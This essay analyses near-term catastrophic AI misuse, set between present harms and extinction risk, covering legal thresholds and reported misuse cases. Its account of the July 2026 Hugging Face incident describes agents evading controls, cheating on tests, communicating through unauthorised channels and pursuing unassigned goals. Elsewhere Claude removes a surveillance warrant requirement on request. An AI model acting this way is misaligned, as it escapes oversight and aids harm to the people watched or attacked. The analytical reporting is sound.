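# Near-term catastrophic misuse of AI, between present harms and existential risk

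## The division between present harms and existential risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising faces, ranking job applicants or writing text and code. Some of these systems already hurt people, and some researchers fear that later ones could end humanity. Since 2023, much of the public argument about AI has been over which of these two concerns deserves more attention.

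That argument centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In early 2023 the best known was OpenAI's GPT-4, which could hold a conversation and write essays and working computer code.

Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, including discrimination, surveillance, fraud, the exploitation of workers and errors in public services. An August 2023 Scientific American essay co-written by the linguist Emily M. Bender cites wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography (fabricated sexual images of real people) and management software that cheats workers of their wages. Few of these need a frontier model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

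Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives three AI examples: advanced systems could kill everyone, permanently take control from people, or help set up a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. People would still be alive in the last two cases, but the 2023 dispute was mostly about extinction.

### The quarrel of 2023

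The division began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk signed early, and the letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The institute gave mixed reasons, asking in the same paragraph whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us.

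The institute cited a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The paper covers the environmental costs and built-in biases of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Its listed authors, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduced their list of harms: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

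The four agreed with parts of the letter. They supported watermarks that would help people tell synthetic media from real media, and had proposed such measures themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the sensible proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell's moral objection: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

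Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories besides the most prominent, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to see how many others shared their concern.

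*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, asks why extinction should get a sentence of its own when a pandemic was still under way and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It also questions the signatories' sincerity, arguing that company leaders who believed their current or next systems might kill everyone ought to shut down their data centres. That argument is stronger against someone who thought extinction imminent than against someone who thinks it possible in twenty years and wants to start preparing.

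In late June *Nature* joined in with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, who have both helped to lead Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and irresponsible for such an influential journal to dismiss the larger danger.

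### What each side faults in the other

The two sides roughly match two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates both, as organised fields, to the mid-2010s. AI ethics came from older work on how algorithms affect society, and grew as deployed systems began to do visible damage. AI safety began with arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them if its goals differed from theirs. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how a later paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", turned that concern into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the reward it learns from.

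They also describe a difference in diagnosis. If a hiring program marks women down, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would look at the history of unequal hiring that the program has learned and now repeats on a large scale. A better-specified objective might satisfy the safety researcher, but the ethics researcher would also want to know who chose the program, whose interests it serves and who is accountable for the result.

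*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints each side makes. Ethics researchers say that nobody has properly explained how an AI system would wipe out humanity, and that the probabilities given for this have no evidence behind them. They consider the people issuing the warnings too alike in education, wealth, race and sex to speak for everyone. They also note that a company benefits when its product is described as powerful enough to end the world. Many think the subject draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now.

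Another objection concerns the arithmetic behind longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions because so many people may live then. Suppose a trillion people could live in future and some technology has a 1% chance of preventing their existence. The expected loss is ten billion lives, more than today's world population. By this calculation, avoiding that loss matters more than any present injustice, even if the 1% is little better than a guess. Writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* that such sums present personal judgements as if they were measured frequencies, and leave no room for rights, which cannot be added up in this way. They say explicitly that they take long-term risks seriously, but they reject a method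 of comparison that decides the result before anyone has looked at the evidence.

Safety researchers can acknowledge all of the present harms and still worry about extinction. Two of them, Brauner and Chan (2023), argued to a general audience in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the danger of extinction is no reason to stop talking about harms today. Safety researchers object to how quickly critics dismiss the larger danger. As Bristow and colleagues report it, safety researchers see capabilities growing unpredictably and no reliable method for giving an AI system goals compatible with human ones. They expected arguments from critics but hear jibes, such as "spicy autocorrect" for a large language model.

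Price and Connelly's argument for caution doesn't depend on longtermism. The worse a possible failure, they write, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the species, Price and Connelly suggest using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit. This standard is for deciding when to ignore a risk and doesn't estimate how large the risk from AI is, so a critic can accept it and still ask for evidence that the danger exceeds the limit.

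Apart from accusations of bad faith, safety researchers and ethics researchers disagree about both facts and values. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement: safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers put the chance of this in the foreseeable future at close to zero. On values, safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, and to seek the greatest total benefit, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone could change their mind about the facts without changing their values, or change their values without changing their mind about the facts.

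### How far the two camps are real

Bristow and colleagues describe these two camps mainly to argue against the picture, which they call a caricature. On their account, people disagree about AI along many lines, including whether companies should release powerful models openly, how much power those companies should hold, and whether current systems are a real advance. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The two camps also leave out accelerationists who want AI to develop faster, security professionals, open-source programmers, and people in poorer countries with priorities of their own. The usual labels mislead too, since bias is hardly a "short-term" problem if it will last for decades.

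Events in 2023 partly support them. Gebru, a leading critic of the pause letter, and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, who shared the statement and wrote that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention". In October the Future of Life Institute joined a youth group, Encode Justice, in a letter whose title mentioned addressing both present harms and emerging threats.

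Studies of who works with whom give more support to the caricature of two separate camps. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve research conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords to classify the papers and their authors as safety, ethics or mixed. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. But the same method classified 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed. Although keywords are weak evidence of allegiance, this much overlap suggests that the two camps are not completely separate.

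Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked instead at how papers in each field treat the other. (Kasirzadeh had signed the extinction statement in 2023.) They used a language model to score 3,536 papers and classed 95.4% of them as "disengagement". Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, and 59 tried to build something in common with it. The 95.4% figure needs careful reading, because a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, and a technical paper on fairness in lending has little reason to discuss extinction. Still, the open hostility of 2023 is rare in research papers.

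Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would remove the boundary. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which puts bias and privacy in the same field as terrorism and uncontrollable machines. They want funders and governments to judge each project on its merits. Their proposal concerns how researchers should organise themselves, so the harms might still fall into two natural kinds.

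### Two claims within the division

The division of all AI concerns into present harms and existential risk is therefore partly a fact about people and partly a theory about harms. The theory matters more for deciding what to do. It combines two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true.

The sorting claim is that every AI concern is either a present harm or an existential risk. One serious concern that meets neither definition would refute it.

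The bundling claim is that time, certainty and severity go together, so that near harms are certain and limited while extreme harms are distant and speculative. This claim is empirical, so evidence could count against it even if everyone kept using the same two categories. An enormous harm that was either near or fairly well understood would be such evidence.

Few people defend either claim this baldly, and several of the writers above would disown both, but the bundling claim still shapes many arguments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) comes close to stating it outright, arguing that existential risk is real but remote, that other harms are more urgent, and that policymakers with limited resources should spend most of their effort on the urgent ones. Its case rested partly on the claim that AI progress had slowed, which later models have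 not borne out. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) turns the same idea into a ranking, with "observable" risks such as bias and lost jobs on one level and "speculative" ones on another. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, four speakers argue similarly that social and economic harms are concrete and near, while catastrophe from human-level AI is speculative or far off.

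Eight speakers in the same analysis take a different position, which is harder to place on either side of the division. They think people using AI as a tool could endanger civilisation, even if no machine has aims of its own. Some participants in the 2023 quarrel also raised this possibility. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, put present dangers first and considered extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely, yet they called mass death from the misuse of much less capable AI "a real possibility". Price and Connelly, arguing against the *Nature* editorial, counted the use of large language models to develop weapons of mass destruction as a near-term threat.

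Within a few years, an attacker might kill a great many people by using an AI system to help make and release a dangerous virus, or to shut down a country's electricity and water. This kind of harm, called catastrophic misuse, would be far worse than the damage AI systems do now, but humanity would very probably survive it.

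## What counts as catastrophic and what counts as misuse

Legislators, companies and philosophers use "catastrophe" for AI disasters of very different sizes, from an event about as deadly as an airliner crash to the deaths of a billion people or more. The meaning of "misuse" varies less, though some writers use it for almost anything people do with AI that ends badly.

### Thresholds in law, industry and philosophy

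California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has one of the most detailed definitions of catastrophic risk. AGORA's archive copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. An attack that killed nobody could therefore qualify. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

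New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that a fall in share value does not count as lost property. Older summaries give a higher threshold, such as the 100 deaths, under the name "critical harm", in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the two states, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that a draft of SB 53 also used 100. The threshold was halved in redrafting, so it is more a legal convenience than a finding about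 where catastrophe begins.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the areas at stake: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. Under the Act, as Emergo by UL quotes it, the harm must also be able to spread at scale. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the kind of harm. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A European Commission press release, which ASIS International quotes, mentions fundamental rights, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control in the same sentence.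 The legal category therefore includes concerns from both sides of the division between present harms and existential risk.

OpenAI sets its threshold much higher than the American states do. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its own models, counts a harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic loss reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other measures for lesser harms. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was preparing another version.

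Academic definitions start higher still. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković write that a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would be a global catastrophe, while one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion would not. They leave the range between these points vague. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) considers whether some future technology could make civilisation very easy to wreck. It defines "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts more than a decade.

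| Source | Term | People | Money | Multiple of 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | 1 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | 1 |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk | No number | No number | – |
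| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 40 or more |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophic risk | 10 million deaths qualify, 10,000 do not | $10 trillion qualifies, $10 billion does not | 200,000 |
| Bostrom | Civilizational devastation | 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion | Global output down by more than half for over a decade | 25 million |
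| Extinction | – | Everyone, about 8.3 billion | – | 166 million |

Fifty deaths and extinction are a little more than eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart. OpenAI's threshold is roughly two orders of magnitude above California's, and the threshold at which Bostrom and Ćirković are sure of a global catastrophe is three or four above OpenAI's. Civilizational devastation is less than one order of magnitude short of extinction, but many philosophers think this last gap matters more than all the others, because survivors could rebuild.

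The money thresholds don't rise in proportion to the deaths. Dividing money by people gives $20 million per person for California, $1 million for Bostrom and Ćirković, and $100 million for OpenAI, if "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. These ratios affect which attacks qualify, though nobody offers them as the price of a life. An attack that destroys wealth but kills few people is less likely to meet OpenAI's threshold than California's. NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, would have exceeded California's money threshold tenfold but reached only about a twentieth of OpenAI's. Its damage equals the figure that Bostrom and Ćirković give as too small.

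### What goes wrong when one word covers all of it

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to compare when forecasters define catastrophe differently. A 10% chance of civilizational devastation by 2030 would be extremely alarming, and would justify a much stronger response than a 10% chance of harm at SB 53's threshold, which a single airliner crash can reach.

People can also mistake evidence about harm at one scale for evidence about harm at another. Proof that a chatbot could help a poisoner kill sixty people would not show that it could help anyone kill sixty million. Killing that many would require something that spreads by itself or a great many attacks at once, and each plan could fail in its own ways. Critics can make the opposite mistake, treating proof that a cyberattack could not bring down civilisation as proof that it could not kill several thousand people in hospitals without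 power.

California's low number still makes sense. The legislators needed a point at which companies must start assessing and reporting a risk, and they had good reason to put it well below the disaster they most want to avoid. A company deciding whether to withhold a model can reasonably set a higher threshold. Bostrom needed an even higher one because he was asking what might justify drastic changes in policing and world government.

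The category between present harms and existential risk has existential risk as its upper limit. Its lower limit must be well above fifty deaths, since ordinary accidents kill that many, and well below ten million. An engineered epidemic that killed one million people would fall short of Bostrom and Ćirković's clear case of catastrophe, but it would plainly not belong with present harms such as biased hiring software. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is a reasonable starting point. Any lower limit will be imprecise, because an attack that killed 900 people would not differ in kind from one that killed 1,100.

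### Intention

Misuse is harm that a person or group intends and uses an AI system to cause. The attacker need not think the outcome is wrong. Members of a sect, for example, might poison a city believing they were saving its people. The attacker also need not foresee the full scale of the harm. If someone uses AI to write malware to cripple one company and it spreads around the world, that is still misuse, because the person intended to do damage.

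Unlike misuse, an accident involves no intent to cause harm. Hospital software might recommend the wrong dose when everyone involved wanted the right one. In a loss of control, the AI system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, and people cannot readily stop it. Slow structural harm comes from many people's separate, fairly ordinary choices. For example, thousands of websites might publish cheap synthetic articles until readers stop trusting any news, although no publisher wanted that result.

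Some writers draw the boundary much more widely. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin counts as misuse any existential catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions, and treats an AI takeover as an accident. This definition includes several kinds of slow decay. In one scenario, companies compete to sell digital companions and entertainment until addiction breaks society down. Another scenario is a nuclear war that starts because automated military systems miscalculate. On the narrower definition, the companions are a structural harm and the miscalculation is an accident.

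Martin's boundary suits a survey of everything that could go badly wrong without an AI takeover, but it groups together dangers that need different defences. Engineers who correct a dosing error can expect it to stay corrected, whereas an attacker will look for a way round each new obstacle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In May 2026 it banned the operator of a service that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, but the operator was back within days.

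California's definition of catastrophic risk mixes misuse with loss of control and omits some catastrophic misuse. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Read literally, this excludes an attack in which a gang uses a frontier model to black out a city and checks every step, although a court might interpret the definition more broadly. The Act also covers only models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so it excludes an attack that kills thousands with the help of a smaller model, even though that would be catastrophic misuse in the ordinary sense.

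### Pathogens and missiles

Suppose a sect wants to kill the inhabitants of a city and asks a chatbot how to obtain and grow a dangerous pathogen. This is misuse because the sect intends harm and uses AI to pursue it, and it is catastrophic misuse if the plan could kill thousands of people. But if the chatbot only repeated what any library holds, the sect would have been just as dangerous without it. California's legislators dealt with this by excluding information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. The definition of misuse has no such exception, so how much the AI helps an attacker must be established separately, with evidence.

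Cases are much harder to classify when nobody declares a purpose. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research on viruses and toxins that could serve medicine or weapons. The scientists, or the services through which they reached Claude, bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and one scientist told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic says it is not asserting that any of them intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further and reported that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. Whether these five cases are misuse depends on intentions that nobody outside the laboratories has established. An account ban doesn't settle the question, since Anthropic banned several of the accounts for evading its regional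 restrictions.

Even the scientists involved may not know that they are working on a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. As a group they were misusing biology, whatever each of them believed. An AI company that saw only one researcher's requests would have trouble telling such a programme from legitimate science.

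The purpose is usually plainer with conventional weapons. The same report covers six such cases from the past year, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case involved a cell in the north that Anthropic does not link to a named group. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a target range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the guidance and control software. They ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code.

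Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had a working weapon in the field, but by the time the company banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

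Designing missiles for an armed group with a coding assistant is misuse if the group means to use them for unlawful killing, but it is harder to call catastrophic. One guided rocket can kill dozens of people, and conventional warheads are not on California's list of weapons. A long campaign with many rockets could kill thousands, but the software would be only one contribution, alongside explosives, factories and launch crews. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) suggests that this contribution is still partial. Researchers had models write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. Its rate across all nine settings was 20%, and no model could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. The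 researchers add that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will constrain weapon builders for now.

A Russian case shows how autonomy differs from loss of control. A small team that Anthropic takes to be freelancers used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The onboard model could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of its code onto circuit boards. If such a swarm killed the people its makers wanted dead, the deaths would be misuse, because the swarm would be pursuing a goal its makers had given it. It would be a loss of control if the drones developed goals of their own and their makers couldn't call them back.

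### Surveillance and targeting by states

Government uses of AI are harder to classify, because governments claim a right to do things that would be crimes if anyone else did them. Anthropic describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the feature that writes a dossier on any phone number. An organisation that Anthropic links to Iranian security agencies claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Its staff used Claude to build a front end for what is probably a government case-management system.

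A state that watches dissidents in order to detain or silence them intends to harm them, so its surveillance meets the definition of misuse. That surveillance is also a present harm. The two categories therefore overlap; fraud also belongs to both, and most misuse is far from catastrophic.

Counting deaths and dollars is not enough to determine whether surveillance on Mali's scale could ever be catastrophic. A platform that frightened a whole country out of political life might kill few people and cause little financial loss. Europe's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights and could cover such a case, but it sets no clear threshold. Repression that became worldwide and permanent would be an existential risk by the usual definition, which leaves no obvious category for severe but temporary repression.

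Military targeting raises a different problem for defining misuse. One actor with links to Iran had Claude use public information to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces. A Chinese researcher built software for suppressing air defences and, halfway through the project, set its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Both used AI to prepare intended harm, but so does any army that uses AI to find enemy artillery, even when it is defending its own country from invasion. Either all of these uses are misuse, or misuse also requires that the harm be wrongful.

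The second reading is closer to how people use the word, but applying it to these cases also requires the law of war and a judgement about who is in the right. California and New York avoided part of the question by exempting lawful activity of the federal government, though neither law has a matching exemption for foreign governments. Another of Anthropic's Chinese cases involves a system for intercepting torpedoes. Its immediate purpose is to save ships, so whether it counts as misuse depends heavily on which side one takes.

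### Many small frauds

AI can multiply ordinary crimes such as fraud. If criminals use chatbots to cheat two million people out of $1,000 each, the losses total $2 billion, twice California's $1 billion threshold. Each fraud is plainly misuse, but it is less clear whether all of them together count as one catastrophe.

Who commits the frauds affects whether they count as a single misuse. Two million frauds by thousands of unconnected criminals are not a single act, and no person or group intends the total. That total resembles a structural harm, although it consists of crimes, and it belongs with present harms. If one gang ran all the frauds through one automated system, its members would intend the total, and the case for counting it as a single misuse would be strong. California's wording requires a "single incident", but the Act's definitions don't explain the term, so lawyers could argue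 either way about the gang. In both cases the total is $2 billion, far below hundreds of billions, although a gang that emptied the accounts of an entire banking system might reach that level.

People concerned with present harms have reason to dislike counting by incident, since a family that loses its savings to a scam is no better off if the other victims lost theirs to different criminals. The rule singles out concentrated disasters because they can overwhelm hospitals, banks and governments at once. It does not measure total suffering, so it is no reason to think that scattered losses matter less.

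### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, and the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to cheating. Agents that could not solve their test problems looked for answers elsewhere and shared discoveries through unauthorised channels.

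The attack on Hugging Face was not misuse, because no person intended it. People had asked the models to break into software, but only inside a test. Hugging Face could not have seen this when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. Between those dates, an outsider could easily have blamed criminals. A definition of misuse that depends on intention helps little while investigators are still looking for whoever is responsible.

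It is less obvious what to call it instead. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described agents that had escaped OpenAI's control. But the agents were originally trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and they chose only the means themselves, which makes the episode look like an accident in a poorly secured laboratory. OpenAI also found, though, that some agents dropped their own tasks and began gathering whatever might be useful to the group, which is much closer to pursuing a goal that nobody gave them. People did stop the agents, but only after more than a week. Small-scale loss of control seems the better label, though the definition doesn't require it.

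The damage from the July incident was nowhere near catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) acknowledges that the incident hurt no one and cost little. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm without any human attacker. But this is a forecast about a stronger swarm, and the July incident supports it only indirectly.

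A criminal could also start such a swarm on purpose and then lose control of it. If he told it to extort one bank and it went on to disable a hundred hospitals he had never mentioned, the attack on the bank would be misuse. The attacks on the hospitals would be a loss of control if the swarm had adopted a goal of its own, but misuse if it had only spread further than he planned while doing what he asked. Investigators might need months of the swarm's records to tell which had happened.

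## The argument that a middle category breaks the division

Before the quarrel of 2023, researchers usually called the two sides "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone objected in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that these terms conflate several different things. Under one definition they quote, an issue is near-term if society is grappling with it today, and long-term if it arises only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Because the first test depends on dates and the second on technology, a harm that arrives in three years from AI only slightly better than today's would be neither near-term nor long-term.

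Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree. Capabilities concern whether an issue comes from current AI systems or much more advanced ones, and impacts concern whether its effects are immediate or much further in the future. Certainty is how well people understand the issue, and extremity is how large its effects could be. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to describe differences in what researchers choose to study, but the same dimensions can describe the harms themselves.

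In one case, a government program wrongly cuts off poor families' benefits because it has learned a bias against them. In a second, a small group starts an epidemic with a chatbot's help. In a third, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any person, kills everyone.

| Dimension | Biased benefits algorithm | AI-assisted epidemic | Extinction by superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
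| Capabilities | Fairly simple software, already in use | Current frontier models or somewhat better ones | AI far more capable than people |
| Impacts | Immediate | Deaths within months of an attack, which could come within years | Date unknown, effects permanent |
| Certainty | High: auditors can count the families wrongly refused | Middling: epidemics are familiar, AI's contribution to one is not | Low: nothing like it has happened |
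| Extremity | Thousands of people lose income | Thousands to millions of people die | Everyone dies |

The epidemic does not fit neatly under either of the two words that seem enough for the outer cases. It needs AI of roughly the kind that already exists, yet it could kill far more people than any benefits algorithm. Even a million deaths would be about one person in 8,300, which is still far from extinction.

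The outer cases are also less clear-cut than they look. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that injustices from today's algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality, which would move the benefits algorithm closer to the long-term end of the impacts dimension. They also accept that the dimensions are partly linked, because studying very large effects usually requires more speculation. They suspect that thinking in two clusters has led researchers to neglect the issues between them.

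### Danger without general intelligence

Much of the fear in 2023 was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything a person can. In the week of the pause letter, the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that people had confused the danger of AI with the danger of AGI. He signed the letter even though he thought large language models had little to do with AGI. His near-term worry was "mediocre AI", unreliable software that very many people use and that has wide access to other software. He gave the example that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world, and argued that the damage something can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which is often a matter of access.

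Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just warned that criminals could use language models for fraud and impersonation, and that terrorists could use them to gather information. Marcus suggested that terrorism of this kind, perhaps combined with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate spread of pathogens worse than Covid-19, killing a great many people even if humanity survived. Europol's warning supports only the first part of this account, and doesn't show that such misuse could lead to a nuclear war or a pandemic.

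The argument does not depend on frontier models being mediocre, and at many things they no longer are. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* applies it to models with very uneven abilities. If models remain superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, the first harms to a whole society should come from a system that excels in one dangerous field and is mediocre everywhere else. For example, an expert might design a new weapon with a specialised biological model that could not book a flight. People who think AGI is decades away, or that the term is too vague to use, still have to deal with this possibility.

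Transformer makes an exception for loss of control, which it treats as depending on AGI. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes even that exception doubtful for small-scale cases, unless OpenAI's agents already counted as AGI.

### The medium term

Amodei (2023) made a version of the argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* sorted AI risks into three "buckets" by timescale. Short-term risks come from current systems or ones about to appear, and include bias, loss of privacy, factual errors and propaganda. Medium-term risks were two to three years away, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. Long-term risks come from autonomous systems that people struggle to control, and at the extreme they threaten humanity as a whole.

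Amodei asked the senators to focus on medium-term risks. In his spoken remarks, he said that these risks "present an alarming combination of imminence and severity" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Risks that are both imminent and severe would contradict the bundling claim that near harms are limited and extreme harms are distant. Amodei wanted regulators to give this kind of misuse top priority when testing models. He thought the long-term risks were too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle easily, and hoped that work on nearer ones would serve as practice.

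Amodei conceded that the effects of AI on employment don't fit neatly into any of his three categories, and he mentioned misuse again under the long-term risks. At the same hearing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also listed three risks in sequence, but he put disinformation in the middle, between discrimination and the loss of control of superhuman AI. Both witnesses had a middle category, but they disagreed about what belonged in it.

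A category defined by when its risks will arrive also stops being useful once that date passes. Amodei's two to three years ended in July 2026. By then he had stopped sorting risks by time. *The Adolescence of Technology* sorts them mainly by who does the harm and why: an AI system might act on its own, a terrorist might use one to destroy, or a dictator might use one to seize power. It has two more categories, for economic disruption and for the indirect effects of very rapid change. Amodei also thought that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields might be only one or two years away. If he is right, loss of control could arrive at about the same time as catastrophic misuse, and dates will no longer distinguish the two.

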